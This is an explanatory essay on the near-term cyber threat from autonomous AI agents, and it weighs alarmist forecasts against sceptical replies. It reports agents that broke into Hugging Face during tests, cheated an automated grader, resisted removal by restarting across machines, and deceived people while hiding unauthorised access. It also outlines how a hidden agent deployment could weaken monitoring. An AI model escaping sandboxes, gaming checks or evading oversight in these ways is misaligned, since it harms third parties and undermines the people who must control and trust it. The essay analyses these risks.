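# The near-term security threat from autonomous AI agents

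## What autonomous agents are and what counts as a serious near-term threat

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or other software. People use agents to write programs, do research, answer customers and buy things online. An agent that can do such work can also do much of the work of breaking into a computer. During 2026 criminals and states used agents in attacks, and in several safety tests agents broke into real organisations although nobody had asked them to. Experts disagree about how much danger this adds over the next year or so, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for different events.

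### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds with text, so someone who asks it how to repair a broken website still has to open the files and make the changes. An agent does that work itself. The two may use the same model, but they differ in the software that developers build around it, called scaffolding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a memory, a browser and a computer interface.

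An agent works in a loop. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a first action. The scaffolding carries out that action and passes the result, such as a web page or an error message, back to the model. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the model treats the goal as met or somebody stops it. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly defines an agentic model as one that can perceive, reason, plan and act independently towards specific goals.

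An agent's autonomy is the share of a task it completes without a person choosing or correcting its steps. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its Claude models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Figures like this need careful interpretation because the remaining 10–20% may contain the choices on which the attack depends.

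### The stages of an intrusion

In outline, an attacker finds a way in, gains control of a machine or an account, moves further through the network, and then takes or damages something. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides the process into four slightly different stages: "survey" (studying the target for weaknesses), "delivery" (getting into a position to use one), "breach", and "affect", which covers everything after the breach. A persistent attacker may repeat these stages many times, and defenders can interrupt the attack at any of them. An agent that performs one stage well is therefore some way from being able to carry out all of them in sequence.

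Attackers usually get in through a vulnerability. In the narrow sense this is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, but the NCSC also counts features open to abuse and human mistakes, such as leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. In 2016 some zero-days already sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds.

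*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the successful attacks the NCSC saw in the year to August 2026 relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or the deception of staff. An agent can therefore be dangerous without discovering anything new. An agent that does discover new flaws lowers the cost of the most advanced attacks, which only well-funded groups could previously afford.

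### Safeguards and where they sit

Developers try to stop their models from helping attackers at several points. They train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. After it has learned from a very large body of text, they reward some answers and penalise others until it turns down most requests for help with an attack. They also run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous, such as a request to write malicious software. Other safeguards apply to customer accounts. Providers monitor how customers use the service and shut out those they link to known attackers. Under vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, a company releases a strong model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has approved.

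All of these safeguards sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes progress in layering them, but also that people trying to get around them still succeed at a high rate. Refusal is particularly weak in agents because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does when it runs as a chatbot.

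Account controls are cruder but can be very effective. Security researchers have found experimental malware that, while running, contacts an AI service for new code that antivirus programs will not recognise. The provider can stop this by suspending the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid relying on an account by building the model into the malware, but at the start of 2026 capable models were still too large for this.

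An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download and run. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but a user can remove it by training the model further on harmful examples. Classifiers and account monitoring normally run on the provider's computers, so the download doesn't include them. Someone who runs the model on a private machine has no account for the provider to suspend, and no outsider sees the requests. The developer also can't take the model back. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find another. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, although nobody had publicly documented such a theft by December 2025.

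This matters in the near term because open-weight models, which can be downloaded, are not far behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to eight months. If the lag stays in that range, abilities found only in closed models at the end of 2026 will be available for download before the end of 2027, without providers' safeguards. These estimates rest largely on general benchmarks, so the lag in hacking skill could be longer or shorter.

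During testing, testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards because they can learn little about how well it could attack if it refuses to. The main barrier left between the model and the outside world is then the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems.

### Three threats that go by one name

The phrase "AI cyberattack" covers misuse, unsanctioned attacks and self-sustaining agents, and each calls for different defences.

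Misuse is people deliberately using AI to attack others. A criminal gang might use an agent to get money, or an intelligence service to get secrets, because the agent saves them labour or supplies skill they lack. Model refusals, classifiers and account monitoring exist chiefly to prevent misuse. When these safeguards fail, the victim faces an attacker whose aims, and perhaps mistakes, are familiar.

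An unsanctioned attack is an intrusion that an agent carries out without any person requesting or approving it. The agent breaks in as a means of completing some other task. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no human directed the individual steps. Checking customers' accounts does little to prevent such attacks, because the customer may be honest or may be the developer itself. Protection has to come from the agent's training, the sandbox, and monitoring by people or programs.

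A self-sustaining agent would keep running without an operator. It would need to copy itself to new machines and run there, which researchers call self-replication. It would also need computing power, probably some money, and ways to survive attempts to remove it. This is an extreme form of what the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls loss of control, meaning that people cannot rely on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together in the Hugging Face incident. People stopped that incident, but the panel did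 not take this as assurance about more capable agents. It also did not predict severe loss of control.

One threat can turn into another, as when a criminal releases an agent and loses contact with it while it keeps running. But evidence of one threat is only weak evidence of the others. A gang could automate its thefts even if no agent could pay for its own servers. Similarly, if an agent gets out of a badly built sandbox to finish a test, that doesn't show it would try to survive afterward.

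### "Near term" and "serious"

"Near term" means roughly the 12 to 18 months from December 2026. That is long enough for open-weight models to catch up with the closed models of late 2026, if the estimated lag holds, but most organisations will still be running much of the software they run now.

Official warnings cover similar periods, but their differences affect how to score them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The NCSC made a more specific forecast in November 2026. It judged, as Constantin reported, that ransomware attackers, who lock up a victim's data until the victim pays, were "highly likely" to have used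 AI-powered malware against critical national infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's own notice, *Cyber chief*, gives the period as two years, to November 2028. An attack in autumn 2028 would match the headline's forecast but fall outside the near term.

How serious a threat is depends on how likely it is within that period, how much damage it would do, and how hard it would be to contain once it had begun. Risk estimates usually cover likelihood and damage. Containment is included here because agents vary so much in how hard they are to stop. A developer can end an attack by an agent on its own servers by stopping the program. But if an agent runs from downloaded weights on hijacked machines, defenders have to find every copy, and the machines may be in dozens of countries, with owners who have noticed nothing.

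### A scale of four outcomes

Predictions about agents are easier to compare on a common scale. The four outcomes below run roughly from the least severe to the most.

1. More ordinary breaches. Agents help attackers break into more organisations, or do so faster and more cheaply, by methods that defenders already know. The starting level is high. In the year to 31 August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. British government research puts the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to the country's organisations at £14.7 billion.

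2. A major failure at a widely used supplier or in critical infrastructure. A single intrusion harms large numbers of people who were never its direct target, because they depend on the victim's software, electricity or payments. In December 2025 attackers whom Britain and the EU linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, struck at Poland's energy grid, and the NCSC said that success could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover belongs near the lower edge of this outcome. It cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC held that it contributed to Britain's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

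3. A lasting network of agents that is hard to shut down. Copies of an agent run on many hijacked machines and replace the ones that defenders remove. It would resemble a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under common control, except that the agents could change their methods as they went. A criminal might be in charge of it, or nobody. Such a network could do little harm for months and still be serious, because of the difficulty of getting rid of it.

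4. Internet-scale disruption. Services fail across many countries at once, beyond what the affected organisations can repair one by one. The early internet offers a small precedent. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected several thousand computers within about a day, perhaps a tenth of those then online. The warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about an AI-run botnet belongs at this upper end of the scale.

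The outcomes do not match the threats one to one. Misuse could lead to any of the four. Self-sustaining agents would be the third outcome by definition, and might also cause the fourth. Internet-scale disruption could also happen without a lasting network, if something spread quickly and died out within days. Two experts can therefore seem to disagree and both be right, if one expects many more ordinary breaches and the other doubts that agents will bring down the internet.

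### The summer of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. Two months later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026, *When AI Agents Attack*). In late July, OpenAI disclosed what it called the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within weeks, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026). In late September, Martin added Google to the companies whose models had reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.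 *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that members of the US Congress had demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The analysts ABC News interviewed drew different lessons from these incidents. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asked how a rural hospital or an energy grid would cope if a well-secured technology company could not. Others pointed out that the testers had deliberately removed safeguards and that every agent had been working towards an objective set by people.

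## The view that agents could do internet-scale damage within a year

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who treated the summer's incidents as a serious warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to keep rising if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

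The period he named runs from March to September 2027. He was describing the last two of the four outcomes on the scale together: a lasting network that is hard to shut down, and disruption in many countries at once. This would cost roughly ten or more times what British organisations lose to malicious cyber activity in a year.

Amodei warned that a swarm might be able to do this by then, but he did not predict that it would happen. According to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, the warning applied only if companies did not devote more time to safeguards.

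Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. His forecast therefore combines the agents' behaviour in July 2026 with the skill he expected models to have in 2027.

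Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry needed to slow down. Altman also matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. His response supports the remedy, and only indirectly the forecast about a botnet.

### The argument in five premises

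Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would unfold. Others who share the worry have filled in some of the steps. Together they rely on five premises, each part observation and part extrapolation.

1. Capability is rising fast. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the major AI companies. That much has happened. The forecast also needs the rise to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and to include the skills for running a vast network of hijacked machines while people try to take them back.

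2. Agents already cooperate in large numbers. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it was not the only case. Franzen reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki, under more than 3,700 names. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents used to communicate. So the cooperation is an observed fact, but it took place among very similar agents that one company was running. Nobody has seen a swarm stay organised on hijacked machines while defenders cut off its means of communication.

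3. Agents' goals can depart from their makers' goals. In Cotra and Patel's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Cotra traced the behaviour largely to test tasks that were impossible by accident. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist, so they looked for ways to cheat. She noted that an agent had also broken out of its containment over an impossible biology task, which suggests that the problem is not confined to tests of hacking. The extrapolation is that more capable models will be as misaligned as those of July, although their developers are trying to prevent exactly that.

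4. Much of the world's software has weak defences. The evidence for this is older than AI agents. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to the Chinese technology column 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). A decade earlier the Mirai botnet took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. If ordinary malware can do this to cameras, agents probably can too. Doing it to well-kept servers is another matter.

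5. Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. A failure at one of them can reach thousands of customers, as happened in 2024. It remains an extrapolation that agents could gain control of such a supplier and keep it long enough to do comparable harm.

The extrapolations are correlated. A large jump in capability would help a swarm to stay organised, get into better-defended computers and compromise a supplier, so all three steps would become more likely together. Misalignment, however, could fall as capability rises, because better training might make a more capable model less inclined to attack anything. Amodei's forecast is therefore most likely to be wrong in assuming that misalignment will stay about the same.

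To be "persistent", the network must also survive attempts to remove it. Patel cited Hugging Face's technical report, which described a fleet of agents that restarted itself across 11 machines, forcing the company to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. This fleet did persist, but only inside one company. On the wider internet, a swarm would also need to find enough computing power to run on, and sceptics doubt it could.

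### One supplier, many victims

"Taking over the internet" seems more plausible if a swarm does not have to break into every machine separately. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage". The agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

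Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, added that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". In Nelson's view, thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. This answers the common objection that agents make many mistakes. Mistakes matter less to an attacker who can try many targets at once and needs to breach only one major supplier, but a clumsy attempt may alert defenders, who can then warn everyone else.

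The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company, is the usual example of how far harm can spread from one supplier. It grounded flights, knocked some financial companies and news outlets offline, and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News. These organisations had little in common except a supplier whose software could change their machines.

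But the outage was an accident, and CrowdStrike soon repaired it because the company knew what it had sent out, wanted to undo it, and faced nothing in the update designed to stop it. An attacker would try to hide the cause, and might steal data first or sabotage the recovery, so an attack could do more harm than the outage did. But an attack would also be harder to carry out. CrowdStrike already had its customers' permission to update their machines, while agents would first have to break into the supplier, which is the hardest part. Agents building a botnet would also have to keep the machines running, because they can't control computers that have crashed.

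Two events of 2026 bear more directly on whether AI could get that far. Franzen reported that in May agents targeted RubyGems, a repository of code packages for the Ruby programming language, and that researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own but said they had carried out only "benign tasks", according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the owners' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that project, so it is evidence of what AI adds to human skill, not of what a swarm could do alone. Neither event caused damage close to that of 2024, but both involved the kind of shared service on which Madduluri's argument depends.

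### From Hugging Face to hospitals

Jason Hausenloy asked how a rural hospital or an energy grid would cope with agents that Hugging Face could not keep out, which implies that weaker targets would fare worse. Other evidence supports the part of this argument that concerns access. ABC News reported that when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, the organisations did not notice. According to Hürriyet Daily News, a company like Google could strengthen its defences against such attacks, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software.

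80,000 Hours makes much the same argument about banks, hospitals and government agencies. It also names some weaker targets that agents have already attacked, including a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. None of these attacks did significant damage. These cases are too few to settle the question, but they do show that a poorly defended target isn't enough to produce a disaster. The damage also depends on what the agents are trying to do once they are inside.

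The argument from Hugging Face to hospitals is weakest on motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to hold information that would help them pass a test, and a hospital would rarely have such information. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technologies, accepted that an AI system might have no clear motive to attack a hospital, but said a ransomware gang or hostile state would have one and could use the same systems. Hausenloy's argument is therefore more persuasive as a warning about misuse than about agents acting on their own.

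### A hidden presence inside an AI company

Cotra's main worry is that agents will soon be able to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning agents that run on the company's own computers although no employee started them and nobody is monitoring them. She told Patel that if this is not already possible, it quite likely will be within six months, unless the companies' security improves dramatically. She added that she did not have the expertise or visibility to judge that security fully.

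In her account, a group of agents first gains the power to start new agents, as an employee can. The July agents each had a fixed task and a limited budget, and they spent much effort on working out which of them had enough budget left to help the others. Agents that the group launched would not have those limits. There might be only a hundred of them, or as many as 10,000, using too small a share of the company's computing power to attract attention. The group could then try to recruit each new model the company trained and weaken the monitoring that might expose it. Meanwhile, employees would be choosing to hand more and more research over to AI. As they did, the group's influence could grow until it was shaping the models that governments and armed forces relied on.

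Only the beginning of this story has a precedent. In a separate test run in July, OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters, but they were so conspicuous that the security team quickly shut them down. Cotra found it comforting that the agents she studied hardly considered people who might be watching, but she doubts that this will last. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer because they had read that one would check their work, and she thinks they would have worked as hard to deceive human reviewers if they had read that humans would check it. Her guess is reasonable, but her team could not test it because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

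Amodei's botnet would spread over strangers' machines, and its damage would be obvious even if nobody knew how to stop it. Agents in a hidden deployment would have access to a company's powerful computers and might do no visible harm for months. The company could remove them by itself if it knew they were there. The agents would have to get past only that company's defences, so the near-term part of Cotra's forecast is less demanding than Amodei's. Her six months cover only the foothold, and any takeover would come later.

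### Disagreements, and what would count against the view

People who take the danger seriously disagree about when and where it will arise. Madduluri thinks swarms could do great damage today, and Amodei gave a date in 2027. 80,000 Hours gives a range of one to ten years, but for a larger event, a global catastrophe from loss of control. Patel finds Cotra's account alarming but suspects recursive self-improvement won't get fully under way until the 2030s. Cotra is also unsure about that timing, and she doesn't think a slower pace guarantees that people would discover a hidden group.

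Patel also gives more weight to agents loose on the internet, running on poorly secured computers. Cotra accepts that this could happen but considers the leading companies' own systems a far greater danger, because those companies have the strongest models and the most computing power. She expects the abilities now causing alarm to be common in open-weight models in "a couple years". If those models trail the closed ones by only four to eight months, as AISI estimated, she may be underrating the danger outside the companies.

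A new generation of models that no longer attacks unrelated targets when given impossible tasks would be evidence against Amodei's view, especially if the independent evaluators he wants inside the companies confirmed the change. Tests on a simulated network would also count against it if much stronger agents repeatedly failed to keep control of machines that defenders were trying to recover. The absence of internet-scale damage by September 2027 would be weaker evidence and would not refute him by itself, because he wrote about what a swarm could do, and companies might have slowed down in the meantime.

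Cotra's forecast is harder to check because outsiders could not tell a successful hidden deployment from no deployment, so months without a discovery would be only weak evidence against it. Repeated failures by outside testers to get unauthorised activity past a company's monitoring would be more informative. METR has been developing assessments of this kind, and a run of good results would meet the condition Cotra attached to the forecast.

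Hausenloy's argument would weaken if hospitals and grid operators detected and expelled agents in authorised exercises. Madduluri's claim is the easiest to test against events because it concerns the present. Sabin reported that Google and Anthropic have already described criminals and states using swarms of agents to automate attacks. If attackers keep using these swarms and losses stay far below "many billions", Madduluri's claim will look less and less likely.

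## The view that the danger is exaggerated

Amodei published his warning about a botnet on 12 September 2026, and by the next day security professionals were calling it unfounded. They think nobody has justified the inference from the summer's break-ins to a takeover of the internet, though few deny that the break-ins happened or that they mattered. Some add that the AI companies were to blame for the incidents and profit from the resulting fear.

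### How would it work?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, answered Amodei in the essay *AI pacing: the call and the claim*. He wrote that the botnet scenario "is not a credible warning", as Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would survive on the internet, or how it would escape law enforcement.

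Martin's doubt about exploitation comes from the variety of systems on the internet. An exploit usually works against one product, and often only against some versions of it. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) reports Martin's point that nobody had credibly explained how a single swarm could break into, and then keep, machines with so many different operating systems, security products and defenders. Agents could in principle find a new way into each kind of system, but they would have to do so many times, and each attempt would give someone a chance to notice.

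Martin called Amodei's scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". On survival, he argued that it works only if security controls developed over three decades are missing or fail. These controls include network segmentation, which divides an organisation's network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others, and endpoint protection, which watches individual computers for malicious programs. Other defences filter out the floods of junk traffic that botnets send to knock websites offline. Organisations also monitor their networks and employ teams to respond to intrusions, and companies and police forces work together to dismantle botnets.

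The police action against four botnets in March 2026 is an example of that cooperation, but it only partly supports Martin. The authorities were able to strike at networks of more than three million devices, but only after the networks had grown to that size. According to 字母榜, the operators had also been selling other criminals the use of infected devices, which leaves a trail. Agents running a botnet on nobody's behalf might leave less of a trail.

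Martin's argument is very strong against a claim about "the entire internet" but weaker against a more modest one. The controls he lists protect well-run organisations much better than home cameras and routers. A swarm that avoided those organisations might still hold millions of devices, as ordinary botnets have done.

### From hacking something to controlling everything

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson that much of the alarm rests on "magical thinking", in which AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone. He thinks neither inference is justified. For example, to control a power company's turbines, an intruder who reads its email would still need access to separate equipment, knowledge of how that equipment works, and enough time before staff intervened.

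This criticism fits some public warnings better than others. Amodei's forecast was about a botnet and its cost, not human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, came closer to the reasoning Guerrero-Saade attacks. Coxon told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, rejected this claim because the most capable models need hardware found almost only in data centres.

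Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched", and that anyone can keep inventing science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their premises or how they get from the concept to reality. The premises matter because the probability of a long series of events depends on every event in it. Suppose a takeover requires five developments, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. If they tend to occur together, it is higher, in theory up to 50%. Amodei's readers can't work out a similar range for his forecast, because he did not set out the steps or say how likely he thinks each one is.

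Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the mobile security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for agents, because it consists of so many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani considered it more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally". The phrase could mean running hostile programs on a large share of the world's devices, being able to interrupt services that most people depend on, or locking owners out of their own machines for good.

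Older attacks show how much these meanings differ. WannaCry, a ransomware worm of 2017, reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an article by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped it. It spread without anyone directing it, and copies still attempt to spread today. But WannaCry does not control the internet, and the Morris worm of 1988 controlled even less. Amodei's words "persistent" and "entire" describe more than either worm achieved, and it is hard to judge his forecast without knowing how literally he meant them.

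### The agents did what they were told

Another group of sceptics thinks the public has misunderstood the summer's incidents. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that they were "cause for concern, but not in a science fiction-y way". On this view, people gave the agents a goal and a sandbox with a security flaw, and the agents exploited it. Vishal Misra, vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University, made the same argument to the Associated Press. He called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" and said no security engineer would have let such a system run. He said the agents talked to each other because their training had rewarded them for it.

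The disclosures support the point about sandboxes. ABC News found that, of the incidents companies and AISI had reported by mid-August, only the Hugging Face attack involved a model escaping a closed test. In all the others, the testers had given the model internet access, sometimes by mistake. Sabin noted that OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers for the test involved in the Hugging Face attack.

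Guerrero-Saade called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, not of an extraordinarily capable AI going rogue. Ciaran Martin (2026), in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, a satirical newsletter, pointed out that malware researchers have treated isolated sandboxes as standard practice since about 2009 to 2011. Anthropic committed to making them the default for its tests only after the summer's intrusions. Martin also cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who likened the incident to a plane crash after the crew had told the autopilot to fly into the ground and removed the mechanisms that would have prevented it.

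Martin's larger complaint is about responsibility. He thinks a company should answer for a product that breaks into somebody else's computers, as it would for any other product. He objects to calling such a break-in a "cyber security challenge" because the phrase makes it sound like a problem for security teams everywhere.

If the causes are familiar, the remedies may be too. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the American government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Johnson that "we should not accept harmful AI behavior as inevitable or unmanageable". He recommended several controls that security teams already use on people and ordinary programs:

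- Constrained permissions. An agent that can open only the files and services its task requires can do little damage elsewhere, whatever it tries.
- Monitoring. The developer keeps a record of what each agent does, and people or programs check it while the agent is still running.
- Anomaly detection. Software learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it, such as an agent on a biology task that starts looking for passwords.

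The advice the Five Eyes gave organisations in June was just as familiar. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, described it as pretty much what everyone always recommends, but with more urgency.

Hartman conceded that his controls would somewhat reduce agents' capability and speed. This could be a serious difficulty, because companies want agents that can work for days without asking permission, and a tightly restricted agent is worth less to them. The controls also work only if the operator wants to use them. They could have prevented most of the summer's break-ins, but they do not stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. In that case, the victim has only its own defences.

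The argument from negligence is less reassuring than it may sound. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a government institute all let models reach real systems within a few weeks of each other. If the best-informed organisations in the field are this careless, a realistic forecast for the next year has to include more carelessness. It also made no difference to Hugging Face that people had set the agents' goal. Sundararajan and Misra argue well against the idea that the agents developed ambitions of their own, but their argument is weaker against Amodei, who blamed the incident on poorly aligned training and wanted companies to take the time to fix it.

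### Who gains from the alarm

Security professionals use the term FUD for the "fear, uncertainty and doubt" that vendors spread to sell products. Martin's newsletter takes its title from the term and quotes the investor Charles Munger's remark that incentives predict outcomes.

An AI company could gain from frightening people. By warning that a model is dangerous, it also tells customers that the model is powerful. Strict rules may also be easier for a large company to meet than for its smaller competitors. Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, called Anthropic's suggestion of a temporary pause in AI research a "clever marketing trick", according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*.

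Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while technology executives grow very rich. Because her argument is about what people should pay attention to, it could be right even if Amodei's forecast were accurate.

Hutchins makes a similar accusation against companies that sell security software. They and the technology press spent weeks discussing PromptLock, which they called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a research project at a New York university, and nobody had used it in an attack.

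Some of the people who signed a petition in July for slower AI development deny that they had hidden motives. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that he signed because he agreed with the petition and that every other signer he knew was sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would frighten them to believe the signers meant what they said. His testimony is some evidence that the signers he knows are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

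The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Franzen reported that Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's three-part plan without waiting for its competitors. In August OpenAI said it would pause some testing of its unreleased model Astra, which presumably delayed its work. But the reason it gave, "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", could also have been used to advertise the model.

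The best reply to the charge is that people with nothing to sell have reported some of the same facts. AISI, a public body, disclosed two incidents from its own testing. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used a fake identity to deceive people, gained unauthorised access to a system and tried to hide what it had done. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, gave its own account of it, and METR investigated it as an outsider. The Five Eyes agencies had given their own warning in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the agencies to believe that these abilities could no longer be kept from people who would misuse them.

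This outside confirmation has limits. Martin complained that METR's report on a major security incident had no input from cybersecurity experts, and noted that METR later advertised for a forensic analyst. Outsiders also need access. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, wrote that AISI had always relied on the goodwill of the American companies, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not offered AISI the newer Mythos 5.1. Most importantly, the outsiders confirmed the break-ins and the general rise in capability, but neither AISI nor the Five Eyes confirmed that a swarm could take over the internet within a year.

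A conflict of interest makes a company's warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. In an invented example, a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. A company with something to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 7%. If a disinterested expert would warn 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, the expert's warning should raise the estimate to about 32%.

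The sceptics have interests too. Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, and he, Notch and Dhamani work for companies that sell security. Alarm about AI would probably help those companies' sales, which makes their scepticism more credible. But established security firms also benefit if people believe that conventional security works.

### Who has to prove what

Martin and Notch think that people who issue an extraordinary warning should show how the disaster would happen. In October 2026 Anthropic tried to meet part of that demand. Its researchers reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, medium-sized by current standards, could already do many of the separate tasks in self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, added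 that the models had copied themselves across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that the models could get computing power by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices. It estimated that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Martin was not persuaded. He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis, and called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic had answered only some of his original questions. It said such a network might survive because it would have no central point to shut off. But a simplified test network doesn't contain the security teams, rival products and police forces that his objection relied on.

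Others took positions in between. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise new ways to hijack devices, which WannaCry could not do. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's events, but not to forecast it. She said nobody yet knows how likely it is, only that the chance is above zero.

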